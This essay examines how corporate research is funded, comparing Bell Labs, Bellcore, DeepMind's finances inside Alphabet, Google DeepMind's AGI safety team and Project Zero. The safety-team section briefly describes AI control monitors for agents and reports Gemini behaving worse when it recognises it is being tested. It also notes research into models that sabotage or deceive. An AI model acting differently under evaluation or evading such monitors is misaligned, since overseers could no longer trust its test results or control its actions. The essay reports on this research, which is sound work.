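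Bell Labs immediately shrank from about 25,000 people to 18,000, mainly because staff moved to other successors of the Bell System. AT&T put the heads of its product businesses in charge of development but kept research separate. It cut back research in some subjects, including social psychology and the economics of regulation.

At the end of 1995, AT&T decided to spin off its equipment business as a new company, Lucent. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, while about a quarter of the research staff stayed to form AT&T Labs. Bell Labs then received roughly 1% of Lucent's revenue, plus some government contracts. This protected research much less than the old fee had, because when Lucent's revenue fell, the research budget fell with it.

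Closer ties to the business had some advantages. Lucent had a group that turned inventions outside its main business into new companies, and the group had funded nine by mid-1998, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. Under the old system, these inventions might never have left the laboratory.

By Noll's counts, the Bell System's successors together had about 1,920 researchers in 1997, well above the figure for 1981, but only 1,570 by 2001, so the counts show a later decline rather than an immediate collapse. They don't measure how much of the research was long-term. The National Research Council concluded that competition and falling prices had started a decline in long-term, fundamental work at Bell Labs, part of a wider corporate retreat from basic science.

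### Bellcore

The seven regional groups set up a joint research company, Bellcore, with about 3,000 people from Bell Labs. It tested equipment and did research in fields such as fibre optics, mathematics and computer science. Alan Chynoweth, its vice-president for applied research, said it would choose all its work for its relevance to the telephone companies' long-term needs.

Bellcore's seven owners all paid for a set of core projects, but each could limit what it spent on anything else. The old operating companies, by contrast, could not withdraw from the licence contract or control how Bell Labs spent the money. Bellcore's owners were also starting to compete in businesses such as computer sales and software, so each had less reason to fund discoveries that the other six could use. State commissions could still keep Bellcore's costs out of telephone charges.

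The owners had agreed to support Bellcore for about the first five to seven years. They later sold it to SAIC, a technology contractor. Bellcore then had to look for income elsewhere, and it radically changed the scope and direction of its research.

### What carries over to AI safety research

Before 1984, Bell Labs had a fixed funding formula, income that competitors could not take away, and outside regulators who approved the fee. AT&T kept versions of the formula and the approval after the break-up, but long-term research still weakened, which suggests that the protected income mattered most. One case cannot prove this, because the break-up also changed AT&T's products and managers. The fixed formula also seems to have helped, since regulators generally tolerated a flat 1% fee for decades, but several refused the larger, cost-based fee that replaced it.

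An AI developer has no comparable source of income. No public body approves the price of AI models, so a developer cannot add the cost of safety research to a regulated bill. Customers who object to a higher price can also choose another supplier.

Much of what Bell Labs did improved the network of the companies that paid for it. Calls across the United States, for example, needed an amplifier to make up for the signal lost over 3,000 miles of cable, and Bell System researchers spent years developing one. Safety tests before a release can similarly help the division that pays for them, but interpretability research may not.

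Bell Labs supported work without a foreseeable use, but AT&T paid for it out of the same fee as patents, engineering advice and other services that the operating companies wanted. A technology company could similarly charge its product divisions one fee for both release tests and long-term safety research. The Californian audit suggests that the weakness of this arrangement is that once accountants separate the items, those who pay can object to research that does not help them.

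## DeepMind inside Alphabet: how a loss-making laboratory came to report a profit

DeepMind is a British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Like Bell Labs before 1984, it is funded by fees from other companies in its group, but the fees don't need a public regulator's approval and telephone subscribers don't pay them. Alphabet sets the fees, within limits that tax authorities can enforce. Under this arrangement, DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and made a profit of £44 million in 2020, without announcing a deal with any outside customer.

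DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company that has to file accounts every year. Google DeepMind, the research organisation that Google formed in 2023, has staff in several countries and files no accounts of its own. The turnover and profit figures in this section are for the British company, so they cover only part of what Alphabet spends on AI research.

### From loans to fees

Google paid £400 million for DeepMind, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). BNN Bloomberg reported from the filed accounts that DeepMind spent £398 million on staff alone in 2018, when its turnover was £102.8 million. Loans from Google's side of the group filled most of the gap. DeepMind ended that year with total assets of £118 million and £1.04 billion of debt due within twelve months, £883 million of it a loan from its owner. It kept hiring,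 whereas an independent company in that position would have had to find new investors quickly or close.

| Year | Turnover (£m) | Profit or loss after tax (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

The table stops at 2024. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives 30 September as the deadline for filing the previous year's accounts, so the 2025 accounts were due by the end of September 2026.

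DeepMind's turnover more than tripled in 2020. The company gave no specific reason, as Hellard noted in *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. According to its accounts, fees from the rest of Alphabet covered 18% of its administration expenses of £568 million in 2018 and 37% of £717 million in 2019, but between 107% and 119% in each year from 2021 to 2024. If the rest of the group had paid only 37% of expenses in 2024, DeepMind would have lost about £700 million while doing the same research.

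Alphabet's companies funded DeepMind both before and after 2020, but they used to lend it much of the money, which left it with a loss and a growing debt. It now makes a profit because they pay it for research as a service.

### The debt that Google forgave

In 2019 another Alphabet company, Google Ireland Holdings, waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it, according to DeepMind's accounts for that year. DeepMind's balance sheets for 2021 to 2024 all include a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, which is almost certainly the waived debt. The amounts match, and under the accounting policy in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the company adds any debt waived by a parent company directly to its equity (the owners' stake in the company) as a capital contribution.

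The forgiven debt went straight to equity and did not count as income, so DeepMind still reported a loss for 2019. If the debt had counted as income, DeepMind would have shown a profit of more than £600 million in a year when it spent 2.7 times what it billed.

The waiver ended Google's right to reclaim money it had lent DeepMind, but provided no new cash. DeepMind had already spent the money, largely on salaries and technical infrastructure. Its directors describe the contribution as "irrevocable, non-refundable and unconditional in all respects". This is the firmest commitment in the accounts, but it covers only past spending.

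DeepMind reported a profit for the year after the waiver. The magazine CFO quoted Business Insider's view at the time that the waiver underscored Google's commitment, with little sign that DeepMind would make a profit any time soon. At the end of 2024, after five profitable years and a dividend, DeepMind still had accumulated losses of £559 million.

### Why the profit says little about the research

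All of DeepMind's turnover in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies paying it for research and development, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. In the 2022 accounts, the directors explained that DeepMind set its fee by adding a margin to its own expenses, as in a cost-plus contract.

The directors do not publish the rate of this margin, but readers can calculate it. The difference between turnover and administration expenses was about 9% of expenses in 2021, 7% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The operating profit in 2024 was £211 million, but at the 2022 rate it would have been about £79 million. The directors do not explain the rise. Their 2024 accounts also describe the fee less precisely than before, referring to a margin without tying it to expenses.

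Alphabet has wide but not unlimited discretion over the price it pays for internal services. A source told the broadcaster CNBC in 2021 that this price "can be entirely arbitrary", a remark that Hellard quoted, but tax authorities can reject a transfer price that two unrelated companies would not have agreed. The auditors, Ernst & Young, also reviewed DeepMind's transfer pricing policy and tested the calculations. Confirming that DeepMind applied its policy correctly does not show that the research was worth the fee, and the accounts passed audit with a margin of 7% and with one of 19%.

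DeepMind's costs are largely internal to Alphabet too. Other Alphabet companies employ its researchers and charge the British company for them. These recharges, for staff and related costs, came to £1,012 million in 2024, or 91% of administration expenses. DeepMind added its margin and billed the group. Most of the money therefore passed from Alphabet companies to DeepMind and back to Alphabet companies, which used it to pay salaries.

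Very little money left Alphabet through DeepMind's own bank account. In the first half of 2026, DeepMind paid its suppliers about £15 million, according to its entry in *Published reports* (2026), the British government's record of how quickly companies pay their bills.

Changes in turnover are hard to interpret for the same reason. Turnover fell by £202 million in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that research was cut. The directors attribute the matching fall in expenses to lower recharges from the group. Recharges for staff and related costs rose by £186 million, however, so all other expenses must have fallen from about £564 million to £102 million. This may be because Alphabet stopped sending some shared costs, such as computing, through the British company. The researchers could have used just as many chips as before, with the cost recorded in another company's accounts.

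OpenAI has no profitable parent, yet its British subsidiary made a profit of £20.3 million after tax in 2025 on turnover of £293 million, as Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reported. The OpenAI group, meanwhile, spent about $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion. Like DeepMind, the subsidiary works for its parent on a cost-plus contract, and a research company paid this way will normally report a profit whether its parent makes money or loses it. Whether Alphabet can afford DeepMind therefore has to be judged from Alphabet's own accounts, not from DeepMind's profit.

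### What Google promises, and who holds the cash

Every year DeepMind's directors have to judge whether the company can keep paying its bills. They rely on a written assurance from Google LLC, the group's main American company, that it will provide adequate financial support for at least twelve months from the date they approve the accounts. The same promise appears in the accounts for 2017, when DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions, and for 2024, when it reported its largest profit.

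Google's assurance gives research only limited protection, because its purpose is to let DeepMind pay its creditors on time. Google could close a research programme, pay the suppliers and any redundancy costs that fell to DeepMind, and still keep its promise. The assurance also covers a short period. The directors approved the 2024 accounts on 23 July 2025, so the assurance for those accounts had to last only until July 2026.

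DeepMind's profits have not given it savings of its own either. In 2023 it paid its parent company a dividend of £175 million, which was more than the £113 million it earned that year. Its balance sheet at the end of 2024 shows no cash at all. Of its £687 million in assets, other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million and the British tax authorities owed it £212 million. DeepMind places its spare money in a common pool that another group company runs. (It now earns interest on loans within the group, where it used to pay it.)

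If other Alphabet companies stopped paying DeepMind, it would have to collect most of its £556 million in net assets from those same companies before it could spend the money. An independent laboratory with the same net assets might be able to fund its research for several months while it looked for a new backer.

### Where the cost appears in Alphabet's accounts

DeepMind's fee cancels out in Alphabet's group accounts, but the cost of the research remains. The British company's expenses in 2024 were £1,114 million, or roughly $1.4 billion at that year's average exchange rate.

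Alphabet earns most of its operating profit from Google Services, which includes search, advertising and YouTube, and the rest from Google Cloud.

| Operating profit or loss ($bn) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 95.9 | 121.3 | 139.4 |
| Google Cloud | 1.7 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| Other Bets | −4.1 | −4.4 | −7.5 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −9.2 | −10.5 | −16.8 |
| Whole group | 84.3 | 112.4 | 129.0 |

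Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. The loss on Alphabet-level activities grew by 60% in 2025, four times as fast as the profit of Google Services. Even so, the group's profit after absorbing that loss was more than seven times the size of the loss.

Until the end of 2022, Alphabet counted DeepMind among its Other Bets, alongside ventures such as Waymo and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. At the start of 2023 it moved the laboratory to Alphabet-level activities, saying that DeepMind was working more and more closely with the other segments. Later that year it moved the costs of Google Brain, its American AI research team, to the same line. Google Services had carried those costs, so the move slightly improved its reported profit without reducing what Alphabet spent on the researchers.

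Alphabet therefore pays for the British laboratory in two ways. The legal companies, whose separate accounts matter for tax, use a cost-plus contract. In the accounts managers use, shared AI research comes out of a central budget, so DeepMind's margin does not affect YouTube's results.

The Alphabet-level line includes AI research, corporate costs such as fines and the legal department, and gains and losses on the contracts that protect Alphabet's revenue from currency movements ($211 million of gains in 2024). A larger loss on this line could come from more spending on AI research or from a large legal settlement.

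A recent accounting rule has made segment reports easier to read, but it doesn't help much here. In November 2023 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, issued ASU 2023-07. It requires a listed company to publish each segment's significant expenses if it regularly gives those figures to its "chief operating decision maker", the person who divides resources among the segments. The company must also state that person's position and explain how he or she uses the reported profit. Alphabet, where that person is Pichai, first had to apply the rule to its full-year accounts for 2024.

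The rule covers only expenses that Alphabet subtracts to calculate a segment's profit. Alphabet does not subtract shared AI research from any segment's profit, so it reports that cost only as part of a single total.

Reporting AI research separately would still not show what Alphabet spends on safety. Suppose its safety researchers and their computing cost $200 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. That would be 1.2% of the Alphabet-level loss in 2025. Doubling the team or closing it would change the loss by about a thirtieth of the amount it grew that year. Safety researchers write code, train models and use chips as their colleagues do, so their cost would probably be recorded under the same headings of pay and computing. An outsider could separate it only if Alphabet chose to define safety research and count its cost.

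### A parent that has not yet run short

Alphabet can afford DeepMind. Its operating profit reached $40.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Verdict's *Alphabet's Q2 2026 net income surges 298% to $112bn*. Net profit was far higher, but about $98 billion of it came from investments, mostly because their value had risen. These include stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Jurnalul's *Alphabet depășește estimările. Gemini ajunge la 950 milioane de utilizatori activi*. Such gains provide no cash until Alphabet sells the shares, so operating profit is the better measure of what it can spend on research.

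Other subsidised work competes for the same money. Other Bets lost $1.8 billion in that quarter, up from $1.24 billion a year earlier, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi*.

The studies of oil companies in 1986 examined what happened to subsidised units when the parent's main business had a bad year. The closest Alphabet has come to such a year since DeepMind first reported a profit was 2022, when Alphabet's operating profit fell from $78.7 billion to $74.8 billion. DeepMind's turnover fell by 21% that year and its expenses by 19%. Its directors attributed the fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including pay in shares.

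The fall in DeepMind's expenses in 2022 does not show that Alphabet cut the laboratory to save money. Alphabet's share price also fell sharply that year, which may have reduced the cost of paying researchers in shares without any of them leaving. By 2023 expenses were above their 2021 level again. A drop of about 5% in a very large profit is also much milder than the oil crash, so we cannot tell from these accounts how Alphabet would treat DeepMind in a serious downturn.

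### Who controls the laboratory

Formal control passed to Google immediately. On 24 January 2014 three of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, left the company's board, along with the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). Three new directors joined the same day. Hassabis continued to run the research but no longer had a vote on the board of the company that billed for it. One of the new directors, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board more than ten years later, when it had only two members. Other companies in the group paid the directors, at least in 2021 and 2022.

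The founders spent years trying to regain some independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had asked Google for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. One proposal was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would have kept funding the laboratory and received an exclusive licence to its technology. In return it would have accepted limits on how the technology was used, for example in weapons or surveillance.

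Hassabis told the staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

Alphabet had good reason to refuse. It would have gone on paying more than £1 billion a year while losing the right to appoint the people who spent it. It already received the results of the research, so an exclusive licence would have added little. The founders' case rested on risks they expected from future systems, which a shareholder could not price. DeepMind had no outside income and relied on Google's support to stay solvent, so the founders' main bargaining strength was that they and their colleagues could leave.

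The first profit made no difference to the talks. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), which covered 2020, reached Companies House on 29 September 2021, five months after Hassabis had told the staff that the talks had ended. Even if the founders could have cited the profit earlier, Google could have replied that it had set the price that produced it.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined organisation, Google DeepMind. He gained control of more researchers, but DeepMind lost much of its separation from the rest of the company. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) nevertheless states that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company" during the year. This may well be accurate for the legal company, which still billed the same kind of customer for the same kind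 of service. It also shows how little a reader can learn from the accounts about who directs the research.

The directors did change their description of the business. For 2022 they wrote that DeepMind specialised in "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning", which included services to the rest of the group, and that its mission was to "solve intelligence". For 2023 they described the business as developing AI systems by providing research services to other group companies, and gave its mission as building AI responsibly and improving billions of people's lives. The 2023 description of the business is closer to how the company earned its money in both years.

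Three years later, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a second reorganisation of Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, published on 5 August. Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the AI unit and the development of the Gemini 4 model, and now reports directly to Pichai. He had moved from London to Google's headquarters in California the year before.

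Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, described this as a shift of control from London to Silicon Valley and a move from a culture of scientific research to a product-based business. It also reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had gained influence and was working alongside Kavukcuoglu.

That is a newspaper's interpretation, and after a few weeks of new management it is too early to confirm. But the roles have changed, and that probably affects the budget. Kavukcuoglu now has to make the case for the laboratory's money and chips, including those of its safety researchers, and he will be judged largely on Gemini. Hassabis may still protect long-term work, as chief scientist or through his standing with Pichai, but a chairman usually has less say over budgets than the manager who runs the organisation.

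### Dividing the chips

DeepMind Technologies owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024 its tangible assets were worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings, and it had written its computers down to zero. It therefore depends on other parts of Alphabet for every large experiment, though it spends more than £1 billion a year on AI research. If the founders had won their separate legal structure, they would still have needed an agreement about computing.

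In February 2026 Alphabet planned to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on data centres and other capital projects during the year. Pichai said most of it would go to Google DeepMind and cloud computing, according to Banker.bg's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026), which was relaying the Financial Times. Alphabet later raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. These totals include capacity for research, Alphabet's own products and Google Cloud customers, but Alphabet does not publish how much goes to each.

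All three have grown quickly. Verdict reported that 950 million people were using the Gemini app each month by the middle of 2026. Answering them takes computing power, as does serving the companies that build their own software on Gemini models. Google Cloud's operating profit in the second quarter was $8.8 billion, about five times its total for 2023.

That profit changes the argument inside the company over computing capacity. In 2023 the head of Google Cloud could show only a small profit on the chips its customers used. In 2026 Cloud made about 35 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue, and its managers can say how much they would earn from extra capacity. A research team has no comparable figure. Product teams fall in between, since they can point to users and advertising.

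Pichai almost certainly settles the largest of these disputes, since both Kavukcuoglu and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, report to him. Google DeepMind's managers then divide the laboratory's capacity between training the next Gemini model and everything else. A safety researcher who wants to run a large experiment therefore depends on both decisions. Even if Pichai gives the laboratory a generous share, training Gemini 4 may take priority and leave few chips for the experiment.

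## The safety researchers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main group for research on severe risks from advanced AI is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The researchers study how such a system could do great harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims its developers never intended, and how to prevent that. The team competes for chips with the training of the Gemini models it studies. DeepMind has had a safety team of this kind since 2016, according to a recruitment notice it published in February 2025.

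Other staff work on the safety of current products. For example, before a release they test whether a model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and bad enough results stop the launch. Separate teams study cyberattacks and the manipulation of users.

### Whom they report to

Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety team and reports to Anca Dragan. Dragan started as head of safety and by late 2025 was one of the leaders of Gemini post-training, the stage at which engineers shape how a trained model behaves. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah said that if he thinks a model is unsafe to release, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she recommends against the launch to the level above her. Asked whether the team could veto a launch, Shah said that its role was advisory and that Pichai's decision was the one that would count. He thought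 a veto would suit a team that saw the company as its adversary, whereas he saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

Dragan's position helps the team because she can change how Google trains Gemini, which few heads of safety could do, but she also shares responsibility for a product with a release schedule. If the reorganisation of August 2026 left her post unchanged, a warning from Shah now reaches Pichai through Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is Gemini.

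DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council guides work on longer-term risks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*. Google's yearly report on responsible AI, *2026负责任AI进展报告* (2026), describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that advises the board on long-term risks. The Futures Council is the safety researchers' most direct known route to the people who answer to shareholders. Google says the council offers perspectives and recommendations, so it probably does not set the researchers' budget.

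### Size, pay and computing

In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. When asked for a headcount, it said any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products. The team has kept recruiting, but its public notices of February 2025 and July 2026 give no newer figure. In the February 2025 notice, Shah wrote that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, probably had a substantially larger safety team.

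Neither notice gives a budget or the team's share of Google's compute, and no such figure has turned up elsewhere. The closest evidence is Shah's 2025 statement that he was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on his team. He counted only the team's own running costs and had only skimmed Open Philanthropy's list of grants.

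Salaries give a rough lower limit on the team's cost. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offered a US-based engineer on the team between $174,000 and $253,000 a year plus shares. If 30 to 50 people earned salaries in that range, they would cost about $5 million to $13 million a year, or at most 0.01% of Alphabet's operating profit in 2025. The real cost must be higher, perhaps several times higher, because this estimate leaves out shares, computing and anyone who joined after August 2024. Even so, Alphabet would save very little relative to its profit by closing the team.

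Shah wrote in February 2025 that none of the team's projects were short of compute and that he did not expect this to change. He estimated that increasing staff by up to 25% would help about ten times as much as increasing compute by the same percentage. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team still had substantial amounts of compute and that most of the answers from 2025 still held. Both statements come from recruitment notices, so Shah and Farquhar had a reason to reassure readers. But the claim is plausible because a group this small can only run so many experiments at once.

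### Who uses the research

Shah and his colleague Seb Farquhar (2026) also published *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which divided the team's work over the previous two years into seven areas. The last column below lists the users inside Google whom they mentioned or clearly implied.

| Area | What the researchers do | Users outside the team |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities | Staff who manage severe risks across Google |
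| Deep alignment | Study how training shapes a model's behaviour | Gemini teams |
| Agent control and monitorability | Read models' written reasoning and watch AI agents for suspicious actions | Security teams |
| Interpretability | Examine the calculations inside models | Staff who block misuse of Gemini |
| Alignment evaluations | Test whether a model would sabotage or deceive | None named |
| Amplified oversight | Help people supervise systems more capable than they are | None named |
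| Causal alignment | Work out what experiments can reveal about an AI's goals | None named |

### Work that a release depends on

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, is its written policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do serious harm unless Google adds safeguards. These include one level for cyberattacks and others for help with biological or chemical weapons. Staff test a model against each level, using a warning threshold set well below it. Because of that margin, Google may release a new model based on tests of the previous one or tests run a month earlier.

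The Framework creates demand within the company for safety research, because somebody has to determine formally before a release that the model is below the critical levels or that the safeguards are adequate. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, the researchers published this determination in a report that drew on their tests of whether the model could act stealthily or recognise its own situation. Most of this work was done within Shah's team in 2024, but by 2026 it involved a large number of teams across Google, so one manager would find it hard to shut down the whole effort.

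If the testing stopped, the people who approve launches would presumably notice at the next release. Outside readers would notice the missing report soon afterwards, and so would regulators where a law requires a safety framework.

This demand comes with a deadline. Shah told Wiblin that launch schedules matter a lot to the company, and that requiring every test before every release would encourage staff to choose quick tests. His team can ask for more time, but only within limits. He preferred to leave a margin and test on a separate timetable, except where small changes in training could change how a model behaves.

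The product team's timetable also affects how much outsiders learn. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in one test of its hacking ability. It solved one of them by an easier route than the testers had intended, but experts counted it because they thought the model could have managed the harder route. The team relied on a second test to conclude that the model was below the critical level, but published no scores for it because the test was still changing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, accused Google of leaving out inconvenient information. Shah replied that the report is mainly a record of the company's decision, and that details belong in scientific papers. Such a report is enough for the people who approve the launch, but outsiders can't use it to check their judgment.

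Google also controls the policy that creates this demand, the Framework, and has revised it several times. The second version strengthened the safeguards and, by the team's account, made Google the first company to cover misalignment, the pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. A later version added a lower tier of risks with lighter obligations. Shah said that the first version never used the word "commit", and he approved because Google could then keep to what it had written. But Google can also weaken the demand for safety work by rewriting the Framework.

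### Research that found a use

Part of DeepMind's interpretability research has reached Gemini, although interpretability is a standard example of safety research that no product needs. The team's aims for 2025 included safeguards that use a model's internal calculations and work better, or cost less to run, than those that use only its text. Google DeepMind then formed a subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make such methods work in production.

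The result was a set of probes, small programs that read the numbers inside a model while it handles a request and estimate whether the request is dangerous. Reading numbers the model has already computed can cost much less than running a second model to check the text. Putting the probes into Gemini was complicated because it affected many parts of Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar credit the Framework with getting Google to start on such safeguards long before it needed them. The people who block misuse would now notice if the probes failed, but they might take longer to notice if research on better probes stopped.

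The same interpretability researchers also moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a method they had concentrated on for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The method had given mostly negative results on practical tasks. Looking for a practical use may have helped here, because a team without a customer can go on refining a method for years.

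A second example is AI control, which means safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to evade them. Shah compares an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) inside the company to an employee who might be disloyal. The agent has its own identity and few permissions, and must justify each request for more. A monitor reads its written reasoning and passes suspicious cases to a person. In December 2025 Shah called this work very new. By July 2026 the team had published an AI Control Roadmap, built monitoring systems with Google's security staff, and added them to agents that the company uses internally. No customer pays for these monitors, but the security staff would notice if the researchers stopped maintaining them.

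### Research that no product needs yet

The team's long-term plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper from 2025 with about 30 authors. It concentrates on two risks, deliberate misuse and misalignment, and gives less attention to mistakes and to structural risks, in which several systems together cause harm though no single one is at fault. Against misalignment, the paper proposes supervising the model well during training, then monitoring and restricting it in use in case the training has failed. It describes the arrival of AGI by 2030 as plausible. Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* that Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and the team's executive sponsor in 2025, presented the paper as a starting point for discussion.

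Google would have started selling Gemini even without this paper. Shah and Farquhar say the paper helps them organise their research, so the researchers themselves would be the first to miss such planning. Legg and other executives interested in AGI might notice its absence later.

The amplified oversight group is in a weaker position. It mostly runs experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can spot a bad argument. Ending these experiments would not delay any launch or disable any security system. It would matter only if Google later built a system it could not supervise any other way, and by then it might be too late to start the research.

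The team has been moving towards work that has immediate users. Shah and Farquhar wrote that they used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think today's models resemble the systems that could speed up AI research, so progress on one should carry over to the other. In their hiring notice, they expected to spend a growing share of their effort on practical work and promised to keep investing in oversight of very powerful systems. A version of the notice on a research forum adds that the team now has less freedom to shape roles around the people it hires, because it has taken on more ongoing duties.

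These are scientific reasons, and the team admits that its focus on the future made it miss useful work on present systems. But the change also suits a company short of time and chips. With more people inside Google using its work, the team should be harder to cut, but its long-term projects have to compete with duties that other departments count on.

### Limits on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, which carried part of the report. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad. The new rules delayed some papers by six months and required several stages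 of approval, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*.

According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind answered that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traced the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described AI companies in general as keeping back research that they might once have published.

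A rule against embarrassing Gemini would be a particular problem for safety researchers, because finding faults in Gemini is part of their job. Since 2025 the team has been able to publish some of these faults. In one paper, it reported that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises that it is being tested, in this case because it interpreted the test as one of strategic skill. However, most of the team's work on safeguards remains unpublished, as do its recent experiments on debate. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed description of a safeguard may help an attacker, and Shah said that tests concerning weapons contain dangerous information. Outsiders cannot tell how often work was withheld for safety and how often for competitive reasons.

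Delays also reduce the benefit to people who pay nothing for the research. The team partly makes up for this by advising researchers elsewhere, and it counted more than 70 pieces of such work in two years.

### A rich parent in a commercial race

The researchers cite access as well as money as reasons for working inside Google. Farquhar and Shah wrote that the team could study the most advanced models, knew how Google had made them and could do work that would be hard to do outside a leading AI company. They also reported significant support from the leadership. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had a safety team long before he joined and did not need to spend the money. In 2025, responding to the suspicion that such teams exist for show, he wrote that DeepMind's founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when being associated with the subject was bad for their prospects. Axios' *How Google DeepMind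 is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported that Google's cash let scientists across the laboratory do open-ended research with less worry about revenue.

In the 2025 notice, Shah also acknowledged that some people at Google did not take AGI safety seriously and that urgent business pushed it aside, at least to some degree. He told Wiblin that Google's managers do care, but can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because any change to Gemini may harm its speed, its performance in different languages or something else. He advised outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, and to propose exactly what to do and explain why it will not harm the product.

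Former colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory have been harsher. One scientist who left told the Financial Times that the company had come to care more about the product and "less about research for the public good". ITdaily also reported that teams working on Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed current and former staff and found that some researchers thought the focus on Gemini was displacing long-term science. According to another Fortune report that month (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and the company was in a dispute with its staff over defence contracts. These accounts concern the whole laboratory, and there is no evidence in them or from the company that safety researchers lost funding or jobs. However, managers have less patience for work that might further delay a product that is already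 late.

Safety researchers who are unhappy with this balance can look for work elsewhere. Five current and former staff told Fortune that recent departures from DeepMind had several causes, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Many of the outside researchers whom Shah's team has advised now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or the British government's AI Security Institute, and the team's own members could probably find jobs there too. This demand gives Google a reason to treat them well, but Anthropic and OpenAI face the same commercial competition.

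## Google Project Zero: security research for everyone, paid for by one company

Since 2014 Google has also paid for a small security team called Project Zero, which sells nothing and spends most of its time on other companies' products. Its researchers look for unknown flaws in widely used software, report each one privately to the maker and publish the details after a fixed period. Everyone who uses the software benefits, including the customers of Google's rivals.

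### A break-in through someone else's browser

In 2009 a hacking group associated with the Chinese government broke into Google and several other technology companies. *Google's Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone* (Hackett, 2017) reports that investigators found the hackers had used an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer 6. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, asked why Google's security should depend on other companies' products. Google then pressed its rivals harder to fix their software, and some of its engineers spent part of their time looking for flaws in it. Their finds included Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic.

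Evans (2014), the team's first leader, announced Project Zero as a full-time version of this work. He promised that the researchers could study any software that many people depended on, would report flaws only to the maker, and would record every flaw in a database that would eventually be public. The name refers to "zero-day" flaws, which the maker has had no days to repair because it does not know about them. Motherboard's *How Google Changed the Secretive Market for the Most Dangerous Hacks* reported that the team had about a dozen researchers in 2017 and a similar number five years after its launch.

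### The deadline

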